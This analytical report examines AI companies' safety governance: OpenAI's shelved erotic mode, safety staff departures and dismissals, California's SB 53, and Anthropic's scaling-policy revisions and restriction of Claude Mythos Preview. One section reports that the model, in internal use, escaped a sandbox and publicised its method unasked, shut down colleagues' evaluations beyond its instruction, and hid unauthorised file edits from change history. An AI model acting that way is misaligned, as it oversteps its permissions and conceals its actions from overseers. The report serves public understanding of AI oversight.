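In 2025, Altman announced an erotic mode for ChatGPT without warning his employees, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. Hours earlier, OpenAI had introduced a council of outside experts on wellbeing and AI. When the company briefed the council on the plan in January 2026, its members unanimously opposed it. They argued that users could become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that minors would find a way in. One member, thinking of users who had killed themselves after becoming attached to ChatGPT, said that OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". The company had already told the council that it meant to go ahead.

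Employees raised further concerns, including compulsive use, a drift towards increasingly extreme material, and the chatbot replacing real relationships. Engineers were struggling to allow erotica while reliably blocking scenes of abuse. OpenAI planned to limit the mode to text.

To keep minors out of the mode, OpenAI relied on software that estimated a user's age instead of requiring proof of identity. At one point, the software misclassified about 12% of minors as adults. OpenAI had roughly 100 million users under 18 each week, so that error rate would have given about 12 million of them access, although not all would have used it. The Next Web (2026) reports an error rate of about 10% for users in general. The two figures are not interchangeable, because the general rate may also count adults mistaken for children, an error that annoys customers but does not give minors access.

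The launch of the adult mode slipped from December 2025 to the first quarter of 2026. In early March, OpenAI postponed it again without setting a new date. The company said it wanted to put other products first and also cited internal concerns and technical problems, but said it still planned to release the mode. Later that month, it confirmed to the Financial Times that it had shelved the plan indefinitely, according to Engadget's *OpenAI drops plans to release an adult chatbot* (2026).

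By then OpenAI also had commercial reasons to stop. Altman had earlier suggested that erotica would help growth and revenue, but investors thought it would bring in too little business to justify the damage it might do to OpenAI's reputation, according to Briefly's *OpenAI "indefinitely" shelves plans for erotic ChatGPT*. They had just seen xAI's chatbot, Grok, produce illegal sexual images of children, as Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* (2026) reports. OpenAI was also cutting side projects, and in the same week it announced the end of Sora, its video generator.

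Of the products in dispute, this is the only one that OpenAI never launched, but it is hard to credit the council. OpenAI continued with the plan after the council's unanimous vote against it in January and stopped two months later, when the age checks were still failing, investors were nervous and management wanted fewer projects. These reasons overlap, since investors mostly feared the scandal that would follow if children got access. The council's warning may have carried more weight once it also looked like a warning about money. A product that investors wanted and the council opposed would have been a better test of the council's influence. As of September 2026, the mode still had no launch date, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

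## What happened to staff who objected

An employee who thinks a release is unsafe can object during the review, go to executives or directors, use a legally protected reporting channel, resign, or speak publicly. Objecting in a review may have no consequences for the employee, but an employee who resigns can lose income, unvested shares and any further say in the decision.

Staff have won some arguments inside OpenAI. GPT-4 Turbo went through its safety review after Murati checked Altman's claim with Kwon, and employees who objected to Replika persuaded OpenAI to stop working with it. But Murati was a senior executive, and OpenAI had little consumer business to lose when it dropped Replika. The testers who thought the April 2025 ChatGPT update felt off had no authority to block it.

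Taking a concern to the board is riskier, because it bypasses the managers who decide on pay and promotion. In 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher at OpenAI, sent directors a memo arguing that the company protected its secrets poorly against foreign spies. OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the official reason was that he had leaked a safety planning document, which he had sent to three outside researchers for comment. He also said someone in human resources had told him he would have received only a warning if he had not sent the memo. OpenAI told The New York Times that his concerns had not led to the dismissal. The memo was about security, not a release, but a tester with doubts about a model would have to use the same route.

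### The Superalignment team

Aschenbrenner worked on the Superalignment team, which OpenAI created in July 2023 to find ways to control AI much smarter than people. Sutskever and Leike, who led the team, both left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company moved the remaining members to other research groups.

Leike wrote on X that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for some time and had reached a breaking point. He wanted the company to put far more effort into security, monitoring and preparing for its next models. He wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

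The dispute over computing power is partly about what OpenAI had promised. In 2023, it said it would set aside 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date", to be used over four years. That was a fixed amount, so it became a smaller share of the total as the company bought more chips. If OpenAI had spread it evenly, only about a fifth would have been due by May 2024. Executives could have thought they were keeping the promise while researchers found the supply far too small. But Fortune's sources said the team never got what OpenAI had promised, and a slow start would have been little use to a team that had given itself four years to solve the problem.

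Altman replied that Leike was right and that OpenAI had "a lot more to do". Eleven days after Leike's post, OpenAI's board created the Safety and Security Committee, which later delayed two releases. Altman was one of its first members but left that September, when Kolter took over as chairman. Leike's resignation and criticism may have hastened the committee's creation, though the board was also preparing for a more capable model and had its own reasons to want one.

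Leike went to Anthropic, as Nolan (2025) reports in *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership concerns*. A resignation like his moves safety expertise to a competitor. It also strengthens that competitor, adding to the commercial pressure that many who left OpenAI had complained about.

### Agreements not to criticise

Until May 2024, many people who left OpenAI could not safely say why. Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that month that the company asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise it or reveal that the agreement existed. Those who refused could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance there, refused to sign, although he expected this to cost him most of his family's wealth.

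Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He said he had not known about the threat to do so, should have known, and was embarrassed. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI broad power over former employees' equity. Chief executives sign many documents they have not read closely, so his signature doesn't prove that he knew how the company was using that power.

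Within a week of Piper's first article, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their equity. It also released most former staff from the ban on criticizing the company and removed that ban from its standard exit papers. Public exposure worked quickly in this case. The policy was hard to defend, and dropping it didn't reduce OpenAI's revenue or delay any product.

The old agreements also make the earlier record harder to interpret. Before the policy changed, a former employee may have stayed silent because they were satisfied, indifferent or afraid of losing a fortune.

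In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, asking AI companies to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and independent experts. They argued that ordinary whistleblower law mainly protects people who report illegal conduct, and that much of what worried them was legal.

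### Readiness and preparedness

In October 2024, OpenAI broke up another safety group, the AGI Readiness team, which had advised the company on whether it and the rest of the world were prepared for AGI. Brundage, who led the team, announced that he was leaving and that OpenAI would move the other members elsewhere. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier company was ready, but he also gave ordinary reasons for leaving, such as wanting to publish more freely.

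Rosie Campbell, who had worked on the team, left a few weeks later. She told colleagues that changes at the company had unsettled her and that she no longer saw a place there for her kind of work. In May 2026 she testified at the trial of Musk's lawsuit that OpenAI had focused on research when she joined and later focused more on products. Her testimony supports the view that commercial priorities became more important, but it is weaker evidence about any particular release, because a company can sell more products and still test them properly.

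The Preparedness team had more direct influence on releases, since it ran the tests behind them. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded the team in July 2026, which OpenAI denies. According to Constantin, nobody appeared to have lost a job, and the company described the change as streamlining before it sold shares to the public. Constantin objected that no single team now saw all of a model's risks. One specialist might find a model's hacking skills manageable, and another might find its ability to improve AI systems manageable, even though the combination was dangerous. The Safety Advisory Group is supposed to catch such combinations, but it depends on what the specialists report.

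A reorganisation can also weaken dissent without punishing anyone. A tester on a dedicated safety team has a manager whose job is to take bad results seriously and argue for them. If the tester instead reports to someone who is also responsible for building the model, that manager is the first to hear the objection and has a reason to hope it is wrong. It isn't publicly known whether OpenAI's new arrangement has had this effect.

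Several other people with safety or ethics roles left OpenAI in 2026. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* lists Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems; Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics; Joshua Achiam, the chief futurist; and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams. OpenAI lost their experience whatever their reasons for leaving, but people also leave companies because they are tired or have better offers, so the list doesn't show how many left in protest.

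### Three dismissals in October 2026

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, around the start of October 2026. The company accused them of giving confidential information to an outside AI safety organisation, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026). OpenAI said its investigation had confirmed that they "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*.

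The three replied a week later in an open letter to OpenAI's safety committees, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* (Korbak, Wang and Balesni). They wrote that they had followed the company's working norms at the time and had not been the source of a press leak. They argued that if behaviour that was normal a month earlier could now end a career, other employees would have to guess what was allowed. They also said that former colleagues had become afraid to speak.

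OpenAI responded with an internal memo and a public statement, according to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026). The company accused the three fired safety researchers of a "significant breach of trust" and denied dismissing them for raising safety concerns, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026).

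Some of their work had required them to share information with outsiders. Korbak and Balesni had taken part in the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR. The dispute therefore depends on what each of them was allowed to share, with whom, and how clearly the company had told them. OpenAI has good reason to protect secrets about its models, some of which could help attackers. But dismissing someone for sharing too much with a safety group will worry honest employees as well as careless ones, especially if the rules are vague. The written procedures and the messages in question would be the best evidence, but neither is public.

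### What SB 53 protects

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, protects some employees who report danger. It covers staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, such as an injury caused by loss of control over a model. They may report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager above them, or a colleague with the authority to investigate. A company may not punish them for reporting or make them sign a contract that prevents it.

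The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken the Act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident involving certain kinds of dangerous behaviour or help from a model. If an employee shows that their report contributed to their dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

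The largest developers must also let these employees report anonymously. They must update the employee monthly on the investigation and share the reports at least quarterly with their officers and directors, except any who are accused in them. This could give directors a regular source of information besides the chief executive. But a quarterly report can easily arrive after a model's release, since testing may take only a week, as it did for OpenAI's GPT-4o.

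The Act does not cover many people who might see danger, including contractors, outside testers, and employees whose jobs do not involve these risks. It also doesn't protect someone who goes to a journalist or an independent safety group. A researcher who gave METR confidential results without permission could not rely on it. Many serious harms are excluded too. For example, mental health crises spread over thousands of separate conversations would probably not count as a single incident. Other California law protects employees generally when they report illegal conduct, but releasing a risky model is often legal. The Act also gives the employee no power over the release, which goes ahead unless someone with authority acts on the report.

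### Resigning in public

On September 8, 2026, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon announced his resignation on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and he wrote that both were "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026).

*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Coxon thought both companies' safety work was inadequate under the pressure of competition, and that private companies should not decide alone whether to build such systems. He did not accuse either company of faking its safety work. He had worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, and was not a safety reviewer whom executives had overruled. In an interview for *Anthropic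 whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (Mills, 2026), he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but he feared this would happen: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners."

His resignation is therefore good evidence of what some staff fear, but poor evidence of how Anthropic has made any release decision. He had worked there for four months. He left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, which makes it hard to argue that he was exaggerating the company's power to promote it. He also still owned OpenAI shares, and if investors took his warning seriously, it could only have hurt their value.

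Anthropic did not immediately respond to the Associated Press. The company had recently said it would "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, the research on making AI systems do what people intend, replied that Coxon was right about the danger. He put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best but said it had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe. A senior employee could evidently say this in public. His reply also did the company little harm, since he judged its intentions favourably and did not ask it to withdraw a model.

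David Robinson spent three and a half years at OpenAI and wrote the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He resigned and explained why in The Atlantic on October 3. His essay criticized iterative deployment. He wrote that the company had "thrived by trial and error" but that its failures would do more damage as its models became more capable, Bloomberg reported in *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026).

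David Robinson, a former safety lead at OpenAI, described his former colleagues as smart and well-meaning, and blamed the company's sprint "from one launch to the next". He wanted AI companies to copy nuclear power plants, where slow planning and layers of backup keep one person's mistake from causing a disaster (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). He told Simon that the "culture is broken" (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*). OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in research and testing, working more with outside testers, and improving its live monitoring of models. It also said it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage.

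The reply lists improvements to safeguards, while Robinson's complaint was about pace. Both could be accurate, because a company can add protections every month and still fall behind if its models improve faster. Robinson's view deserves weight because he saw the evidence behind a dozen launches, but outsiders cannot check a general judgement about culture the way they could check a claim that executives ignored a particular test.

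### Whether to leave

Five days after Robinson's essay, Yoshua Bengio urged others to follow. Bengio, a professor at the University of Montreal, won the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour (*'We're losing control,' AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio tells AFP*, RTL Today, 2026). In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), he argued that safety work inside the companies does not slow the race enough, partly because it can conflict with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship. For example, a researcher who fixes a model's worst behaviour may remove the reason to delay the model's release.

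Bengio also rejected the executives' defence that someone less responsible would win if they stopped. He wrote that no company or country is ready to build such systems safely, so it matters less who builds them first. He did not expect governments to regulate in time. He warned researchers about motivated reasoning, because for years he had played down the danger of his own work so that he could keep doing it.

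Yoshua Bengio named an alternative, LawZero, a nonprofit he founded to build AI that will not scheme against people. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to it. He was recruiting, so he had an interest in the argument, but LawZero does give researchers who leave somewhere useful to go.

Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August to join METR. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he argued that the public will not support limits on AI unless it can see what happens inside the companies. He wants the companies to disclose more about their progress and near-misses, and to let independent assessors check their safety frameworks. METR can publish criticism that an employee might have to keep private, but it depends on the companies for access.

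Bengio accepts that employees have real reasons to stay, above all that they have far more information and resources than outsiders. They can find a flaw before release and tell someone who can act on it. Benton described former colleagues who feared that less conscientious people would replace them if they left. This fear is reasonable for someone with rare skills or influence over a release, but less convincing for someone whose objections never change anything, because a less careful successor would make little difference. The reasoning also changes if many people leave at once, since a company can replace one alignment researcher far more easily than fifty.

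Staff can sometimes influence a company because they might leave, even if they stay. In November 2023, OpenAI's employees reversed a board decision by threatening to resign together, and they could make the same threat over safety. Wang and her co-authors wrote that 394 OpenAI employees had signed the petition Pacing the Frontier. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that OpenAI would have lost even more researchers if it had not paused some of its model work in 2026. If he is right, people who stayed had some influence because the company knew they might leave. Each safety-minded employee who resigns slightly weakens any later threat of this kind.

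People who stay may fail to use their influence. Coxon said in a Time interview, in a passage Bengio quotes, that many colleagues had accepted the race as inevitable and just tried to make their own work as safe as possible. Someone in that position may do useful research but is unlikely to stop a release.

Because the public record overrepresents conflict, it also makes staying and objecting look less effective than it may be. Suppose, as an invented example, that 60 of 100 serious objections succeed, and that outsiders hear about 2% of the successes and 20% of the failures. They would learn of about one success and eight failures. The company would appear to reject almost every objection, even though it accepted most of them. The true figures might be much less favourable to the companies. OpenAI could reduce this uncertainty by publishing how often its Safety Advisory Group or individual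 testers asked for a delay, and how often they got one.

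## Anthropic's written thresholds and the decision to restrict Claude Mythos

Anthropic's best-known decision to hold back a model came before it had written rules about releases. According to a 2024 Time profile, the company had finished training an early version of Claude by the summer of 2022 but delayed its release for more safety testing, partly because its leaders feared setting off a race. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November, and it already had a huge lead with the public when Anthropic released Claude the following March.

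Nobody knows how much Anthropic lost by delaying, because a chatbot from a little-known start-up might not have caught on. The account also comes mainly from Anthropic's leaders, and it makes them look good. In September 2023 the company published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first safety framework of its kind, to make such decisions depend less on the judgement of whoever was in charge. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks.

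### Claude Opus 4 and the stricter safeguards

The policy required Anthropic to have a matching set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL), in place if a model reached a capability threshold. Anthropic's models before May 2025 needed only ASL-2. The stricter ASL-3 was for models that could, among other things, significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes itself as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models" capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

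In May 2025, as Anthropic prepared to release Claude Opus 4, it could no longer show that the model was below the weapons threshold, but it couldn't show that the model was above it either. Looking back the following February, Anthropic (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it had lost its best argument that the risk was low. But a model can answer questions about viruses without being able to guide a novice through the laboratory work. Anthropic supported a long trial in a real laboratory, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available before such studies finish.

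Under the policy then in force, the decision belonged to Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer. Anthropic applied ASL-3 as a precaution and released the model. The policy allowed this because it required stronger protection for a model above the threshold but did not require the company to withhold it. Anthropic had published its plans for that protection in October 2024 (Anthropic, 2026). It would use separate models, called classifiers, to screen requests and answers as they passed, and analyse conversations afterwards for anything the classifiers had missed. It would also vet users who needed exemptions and quickly fix any "jailbreak", a trick that gets a model to ignore its restrictions. Other measures protected the model's weights from theft.

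Opus 4 is the best evidence that the policy constrained Anthropic. The company says the need to comply pushed it to build better classifiers, which take effort to run and sometimes block harmless requests. It applied the safeguards because it lacked proof that Opus 4 was safe. At OpenAI that spring, by contrast, testers who thought a ChatGPT update felt off could not stop it without a test score to support them.

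The constraint was looser on security. On May 14, Anthropic reduced the range of attackers that its ASL-3 security standard had to stop. The standard already did not cover highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, and the change extended this exception to all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic explains in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that the weapons danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which a jailbreak was more likely to cause than a theft by one of a few employees. The reasoning is sensible, but Anthropic relaxed the standard eight days before it released Opus 4 and had to meet it.

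### Version 3.0 and the promise to pause

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0. The old version implied that the company would stop training or releasing models if it could not keep the risk acceptable. The new one separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors, such as maintaining ASL-3, from recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The recommendations include security strong enough to stop foreign states from stealing a model's weights.

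Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, which version 3.0 defines as one that could compress two years of AI progress into one year. If Anthropic clearly leads and no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it has a strong argument that it has contained the risk. It will also wait if every competitor with such a model can make that argument and Anthropic's safeguards are weaker than theirs. Neither promise applies when a careless rival is close behind, which is when commercial pressure to release would be greatest.

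Anthropic gave several reasons for the change. If a careful company stopped development while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade other developers and governments to act, but the test results were too ambiguous to persuade anyone, and the American government had become more interested in competitiveness. Some of the safeguards planned for later models under the old policy might also be impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic could have defined those safeguards loosely enough to make compliance easy, but thought this would undermine the policy's purpose.

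Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI, report another reason. Under the old policy, Anthropic could have had to pause for a long time if it declared that a model had crossed a high threshold, so the people judging the evidence had a strong incentive to find that it had not. This is a serious problem for any company that enforces its own rules, and harsher rules make it worse.

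Williams and Freund at first disliked the new version. They thought that breaking a promise to pause would have brought public scrutiny and perhaps government action, and that a report justifying a release despite admitting unacceptable risk would provoke much less. A real pause would also have been a believable warning to others. They noted that many people had thought the promise was binding and that Anthropic had failed to correct them. Other companies might now use the change as an excuse to weaken their rules.

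They became more favourable to version 3.0 after studying the text, partly because the old promise had been weaker than it looked. From October 2024, a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. They already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they preferred an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. But Anthropic had also promised that if it used the footnote, it would make a substantial effort to persuade the American government to regulate. It would have had to explain why it was making an exception, and version 3.0 contains fewer commitments that would require one.

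The new policy added a requirement that Anthropic publish a Risk Report every three to six months on its models, including internal ones that pose significant extra risk. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust normally only receive the report, but they must approve it if Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the danger that other companies' models already pose.

The rewrite fits the view that competition loosens written thresholds, and Anthropic says so almost directly. But no rival's launch forced the change. Anthropic gave up the promise before it was tested, writing that the situation it feared, in which it paused while others rushed ahead, had "not yet arisen".

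### Mythos Preview inside the company

On the day version 3.0 took effect, Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model far more capable than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of the policy, has said he had been pushing for the rewrite for about a year, so Anthropic probably did not write the new version for this model. But training had already suggested that the model would be very strong, and the company's leaders probably knew this as they finished the new text.

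The results worried Anthropic enough that it added a round of testing before employees could use the model. According to its *System Card* (2026), the company had previously let employees use a new model as soon as routine checks during training looked acceptable. This time it kept the model out of its internal coding tools for 24 hours while a team ran about a dozen sets of tests. The team replayed a week of real employee requests, tried to persuade the model to steal its own weights, and checked whether it would hide its abilities. Research leaders read the findings and then allowed the model into the tools.

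The review missed the worst problems. During internal use, Anthropic recorded a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with early versions. In one test, a simulated user told the model to break out of an isolated computer and send a message to the researcher running the test. It did both, then posted details of its method on several obscure public websites without being asked. Another time, an employee asked it to stop one evaluation, and it shut down everyone's similar evaluations despite a warning to be careful. In rare cases it broke a rule and tried to hide it. For example, after finding a way to edit files it had no permission to change, it kept the edits out of the change history.

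Anthropic admitted that it was "not aware" of this level of risk when it first deployed the model internally. Its automated tests could not easily imitate the long working sessions in which the problems occurred, and a 24-hour limit encouraged testers to look for blatant failures. The company changed the training and did not see the same severe behaviour in the final version.

This failure differs from those at OpenAI in 2022 and 2023 because nobody appears to have withheld anything from the decision-makers. The research leaders approved internal use based on tests that were done in good faith but did not measure the right thing, and the company discovered the danger through that use.

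### The hacking results and the limited release

Mythos Preview could find previously unknown security flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and turn many of them into working attacks, with little human help. It solved each of the 35 challenges Anthropic used from Cybench, a public hacking benchmark, in all ten attempts. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws in real software from a short description, it scored 0.83, compared with 0.67 for Opus 4.6.

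A test based on the Firefox browser shows the difference more concretely. Opus 4.6 had earlier found many flaws in Firefox but exploited them only twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic then gave models 50 groups of crashes from the same version of Firefox and asked them to build an attack that could run their own code. Mythos Preview did so reliably. Almost every success used the same two flaws, but when the testers removed those flaws and repeated the test, Mythos Preview still did much better than earlier models. The setup left out some of Firefox's defences, including the barrier that isolates a web page from the rest of the computer, so a success would not by itself have let an attacker take over a user's machine.

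Outside testers reported that the model was the first to complete one of their simulated attacks on a company network, a task they estimated would take an expert more than ten hours. They concluded that it could attack at least small business networks with weak security and no active defenders. But it failed in a simulated industrial control system and found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date isolated environment.

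On April 7, Anthropic announced that it would not offer Mythos Preview for general use. It gave access to the launch partners of a programme called Project Glasswing and about 40 other organisations that maintain important software, under terms that limited them to cybersecurity work. Anthropic wanted defenders to find and fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. It monitored these users for misuse but did not block suspicious requests, because a defender often needs to write an attack to prove that a flaw is real. Anthropic therefore relied mostly on vetting users to prevent the misuse that classifiers would block in a general release.

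In its account of the decision, Anthropic writes "we" throughout and does not say who proposed the restriction or whether anyone opposed it. Anthropic adds in a footnote that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements".

### Stricter than the rules, or outside them

The footnote supports two readings. On the favourable one, Anthropic's judgement was stricter than its rules. The policy did not require Anthropic to hold back the strongest model it had ever built, but the company gave up general sales and still published a system card of more than 200 pages. On the other reading, the policy failed to govern the decision for which it should have been most useful, because it would have allowed Anthropic to sell the model to the general public.

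Anthropic's policy had no threshold for hacking. Earlier versions listed cyber operations as something the company was assessing, but version 3.0 removed that mention six weeks before Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos over its hacking ability. Williams and Freund suggest that the company may have thought such attacks unlikely to be catastrophic on the scale the policy addresses. OpenAI's framework does contain a cyber threshold, so similar results there would start a written process. Anthropic also has a separate document covering its legal duties, which could have played a part in the decision.

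The readings lead to different predictions about the next model. Gaps in the policy matter little if Anthropic's leaders are reliably cautious. But if their caution depends on circumstances, they could reach the opposite decision under more pressure without breaking a rule. Five days before the announcement, Anthropic had revised the policy to state more clearly that the company could pause development even when the policy did not require it. The revision confirmed a freedom Anthropic already had, but gave no one else a way to require a pause.

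Mythos Preview is not a hard test of this caution, because safety and self-interest largely favored the same decision, much as they did when OpenAI shelved its adult mode. The restriction delayed revenue, but Anthropic still charged for access, and a wave of attacks made with its model would have badly damaged the company. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, noted that some observers also suspected the warnings served to persuade customers that Anthropic had the most powerful technology. These incentives do not make the decision insincere.

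### Thresholds that needed interpreting

The policy did set thresholds for other dangers, and Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had not crossed the two most serious. Both conclusions depended heavily on interpretation.

One threshold concerned new kinds of biological and chemical weapons. A model would cross it if it could "significantly help" a moderately funded team with expert support to cause far more damage than COVID-19. Anthropic conceded that under "a very literal reading" this model and many others already did so, because they made such people more productive in general. The company instead asked whether the model could replace a world-leading expert. Experts who tested it praised its command of published research but found that it over-engineered experiments and could not distinguish feasible plans from infeasible ones. In a trial with PhD biologists, no participant produced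 a plan without critical flaws. Anthropic said it would probably revise the threshold's wording to match its intention, and did so in May.

The other threshold was for models that speed up AI research. Version 3.0 set it at twice the normal pace of progress. Anthropic compared how fast its models improved before and after several recent dates, and found that the pace had risen by a factor of 1.86 to 4.3, depending on the date. It attributed the rise to discoveries people had made without much AI help, but said it could not publish the details.

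Anthropic also surveyed its technical staff, who estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. The company argued that this would less than double the pace of research, because progress also requires computing power. A simple model shows what the argument needs. If *P* is the gain in researchers' productivity and *M* the resulting gain in the pace of progress, suppose that

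*M* = *P*^ε,

where ε measures how much progress depends on researchers' output. With *P* = 4, *M* stays below 2 only if ε is below 0.5. Anthropic thought that doubling the pace would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger. Setting *P* = 40 and *M* = 2 gives an ε of about 0.19, and Mythos Preview would then speed up progress by about 30%. If the true value of ε were 0.5 or more, the same survey would put the model at or over the threshold. Staff may also misjudge their own productivity in either direction.

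Anthropic said it held this conclusion with less confidence than for any earlier model. It relied most on employees' daily experience with Mythos Preview, which did not seem close to replacing its senior researchers. That is reasonable evidence, but a threshold that depends on employees' impressions constrains a company much less than one based on a score. The threshold matters because the remaining promises to delay apply only to models above it.

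Anthropic has often revised a rule around the time it became difficult to satisfy or apply.

| Difficulty | Change to the policy |
|---|---|
| A round of tests finished three days after the three-month limit | October 2024: the limit became six months |
| Opus 4 was about to need ASL-3 security | May 2025: the standard excluded all sophisticated insiders |
| Anthropic found it increasingly hard to rule out that Opus 4.6 could replace a junior researcher | February 2026: a higher threshold for AI research, and a separate one for sabotage by models |
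| Mythos Preview met the literal wording on new weapons | May 2026: a revised weapons threshold |
| AI might speed up research while overall progress stayed level | July 2026: this would not count as crossing the research threshold |

Each change has a defensible reason. For example, the original time limit had led teams to rush their tests. Not every revision loosened the rules, either. In April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust gained the right to request outside reviews of Risk Reports. Even so, the changes resemble Vaughan's account of the shuttle more than a reaction to competitors, because NASA's engineers also had technical reasons each time they redefined acceptable damage. Unlike NASA, Anthropic publishes its changelog, so outsiders can see how the rules change.

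### The charge of late disclosure

Critics accused Anthropic of being late to meet one requirement in Version 3.0 that Mythos Preview may have triggered. The company had promised to publish a discussion of how a new model changed its latest risk assessment. It had to do this "when we publicly deploy" a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of determining that an internal model posed significant risks beyond those of its public models. Anthropic published its discussion on April 7, 42 days after internal use began.

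The charge is stronger where it concerns outside users. According to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), the company first deployed the model internally and then gave it to a small group of customers through a research programme. Some outsiders had tried early versions before the announcement. In the system card, Anthropic cited the rule about public deployment as its reason for publishing the discussion. If access for selected partners counted as public in April, it is hard to see why the earlier customer access did not.

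Defenders answered that "public" ordinarily means open to anyone, so the duty never applied. A footnote in the system card supports them by stating that "the model has not been released". Anthropic may have published the discussion voluntarily, or prepared it for a general release that it later abandoned. The policy did not say how to classify a release to selected partners, although such releases were common in the industry.

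The part about internal use is weaker. The 30 days ran from the company's determination, so publication on April 7 was in time if Anthropic reached its conclusion on or after March 8. Anthropic may never have reached that conclusion, because it rated the risk of the model acting harmfully on its own as "very low, but higher than for previous models", and a very low risk may not be a "significant" one. Its admission that it did not understand the risk at first also helps its case, since it could not have determined something it did not know. But the rule is flawed because it gives a company more time the longer it takes to recognise a danger.

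Anthropic's changelog does not mention the charge. Version 3.3, in May, "refines our approach to off-cycle updates", which are the kind of disclosure in dispute. In the July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the duty for internal models applies only to certain risks that "significantly exceed" those the company has already analysed in public. The 30-day period still begins when Anthropic makes the determination.

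The delay probably did little harm, but outside users could have used some of the information in the document. In it, Anthropic disclosed errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security. It thought they posed no significant danger with this model but reflected a standard of rigour that would be "insufficient for more capable future models". It also urged partners not to use the model where a reckless action would be hard to reverse. Customers who started earlier would clearly have wanted that advice, though Anthropic may have given it to them privately.

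### Claude Fable 5 and a hidden restriction

By June 2026, Anthropic had released two successors, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which were the same model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 went first to selected partners through Project Glasswing, and Fable 5 went on general sale. On Fable 5, classifiers looked for requests about hacking, biology, chemistry or distillation (training another model on its answers). When they found one, the system refused it or passed it to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model, and told the user.

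This roughly matches the plan Anthropic described in April in the Mythos Preview system card, which was to block clearly harmful hacking requests, and many ambiguous ones, in any general release. The company found a danger, limited access, built safeguards, and then released the model more widely, which fits the structured-review explanation well. But it had not set a public standard for when the safeguards would be good enough, or for how much vulnerable software the partners had to repair first. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the general release came when the risk had fallen far enough or when the product was ready.

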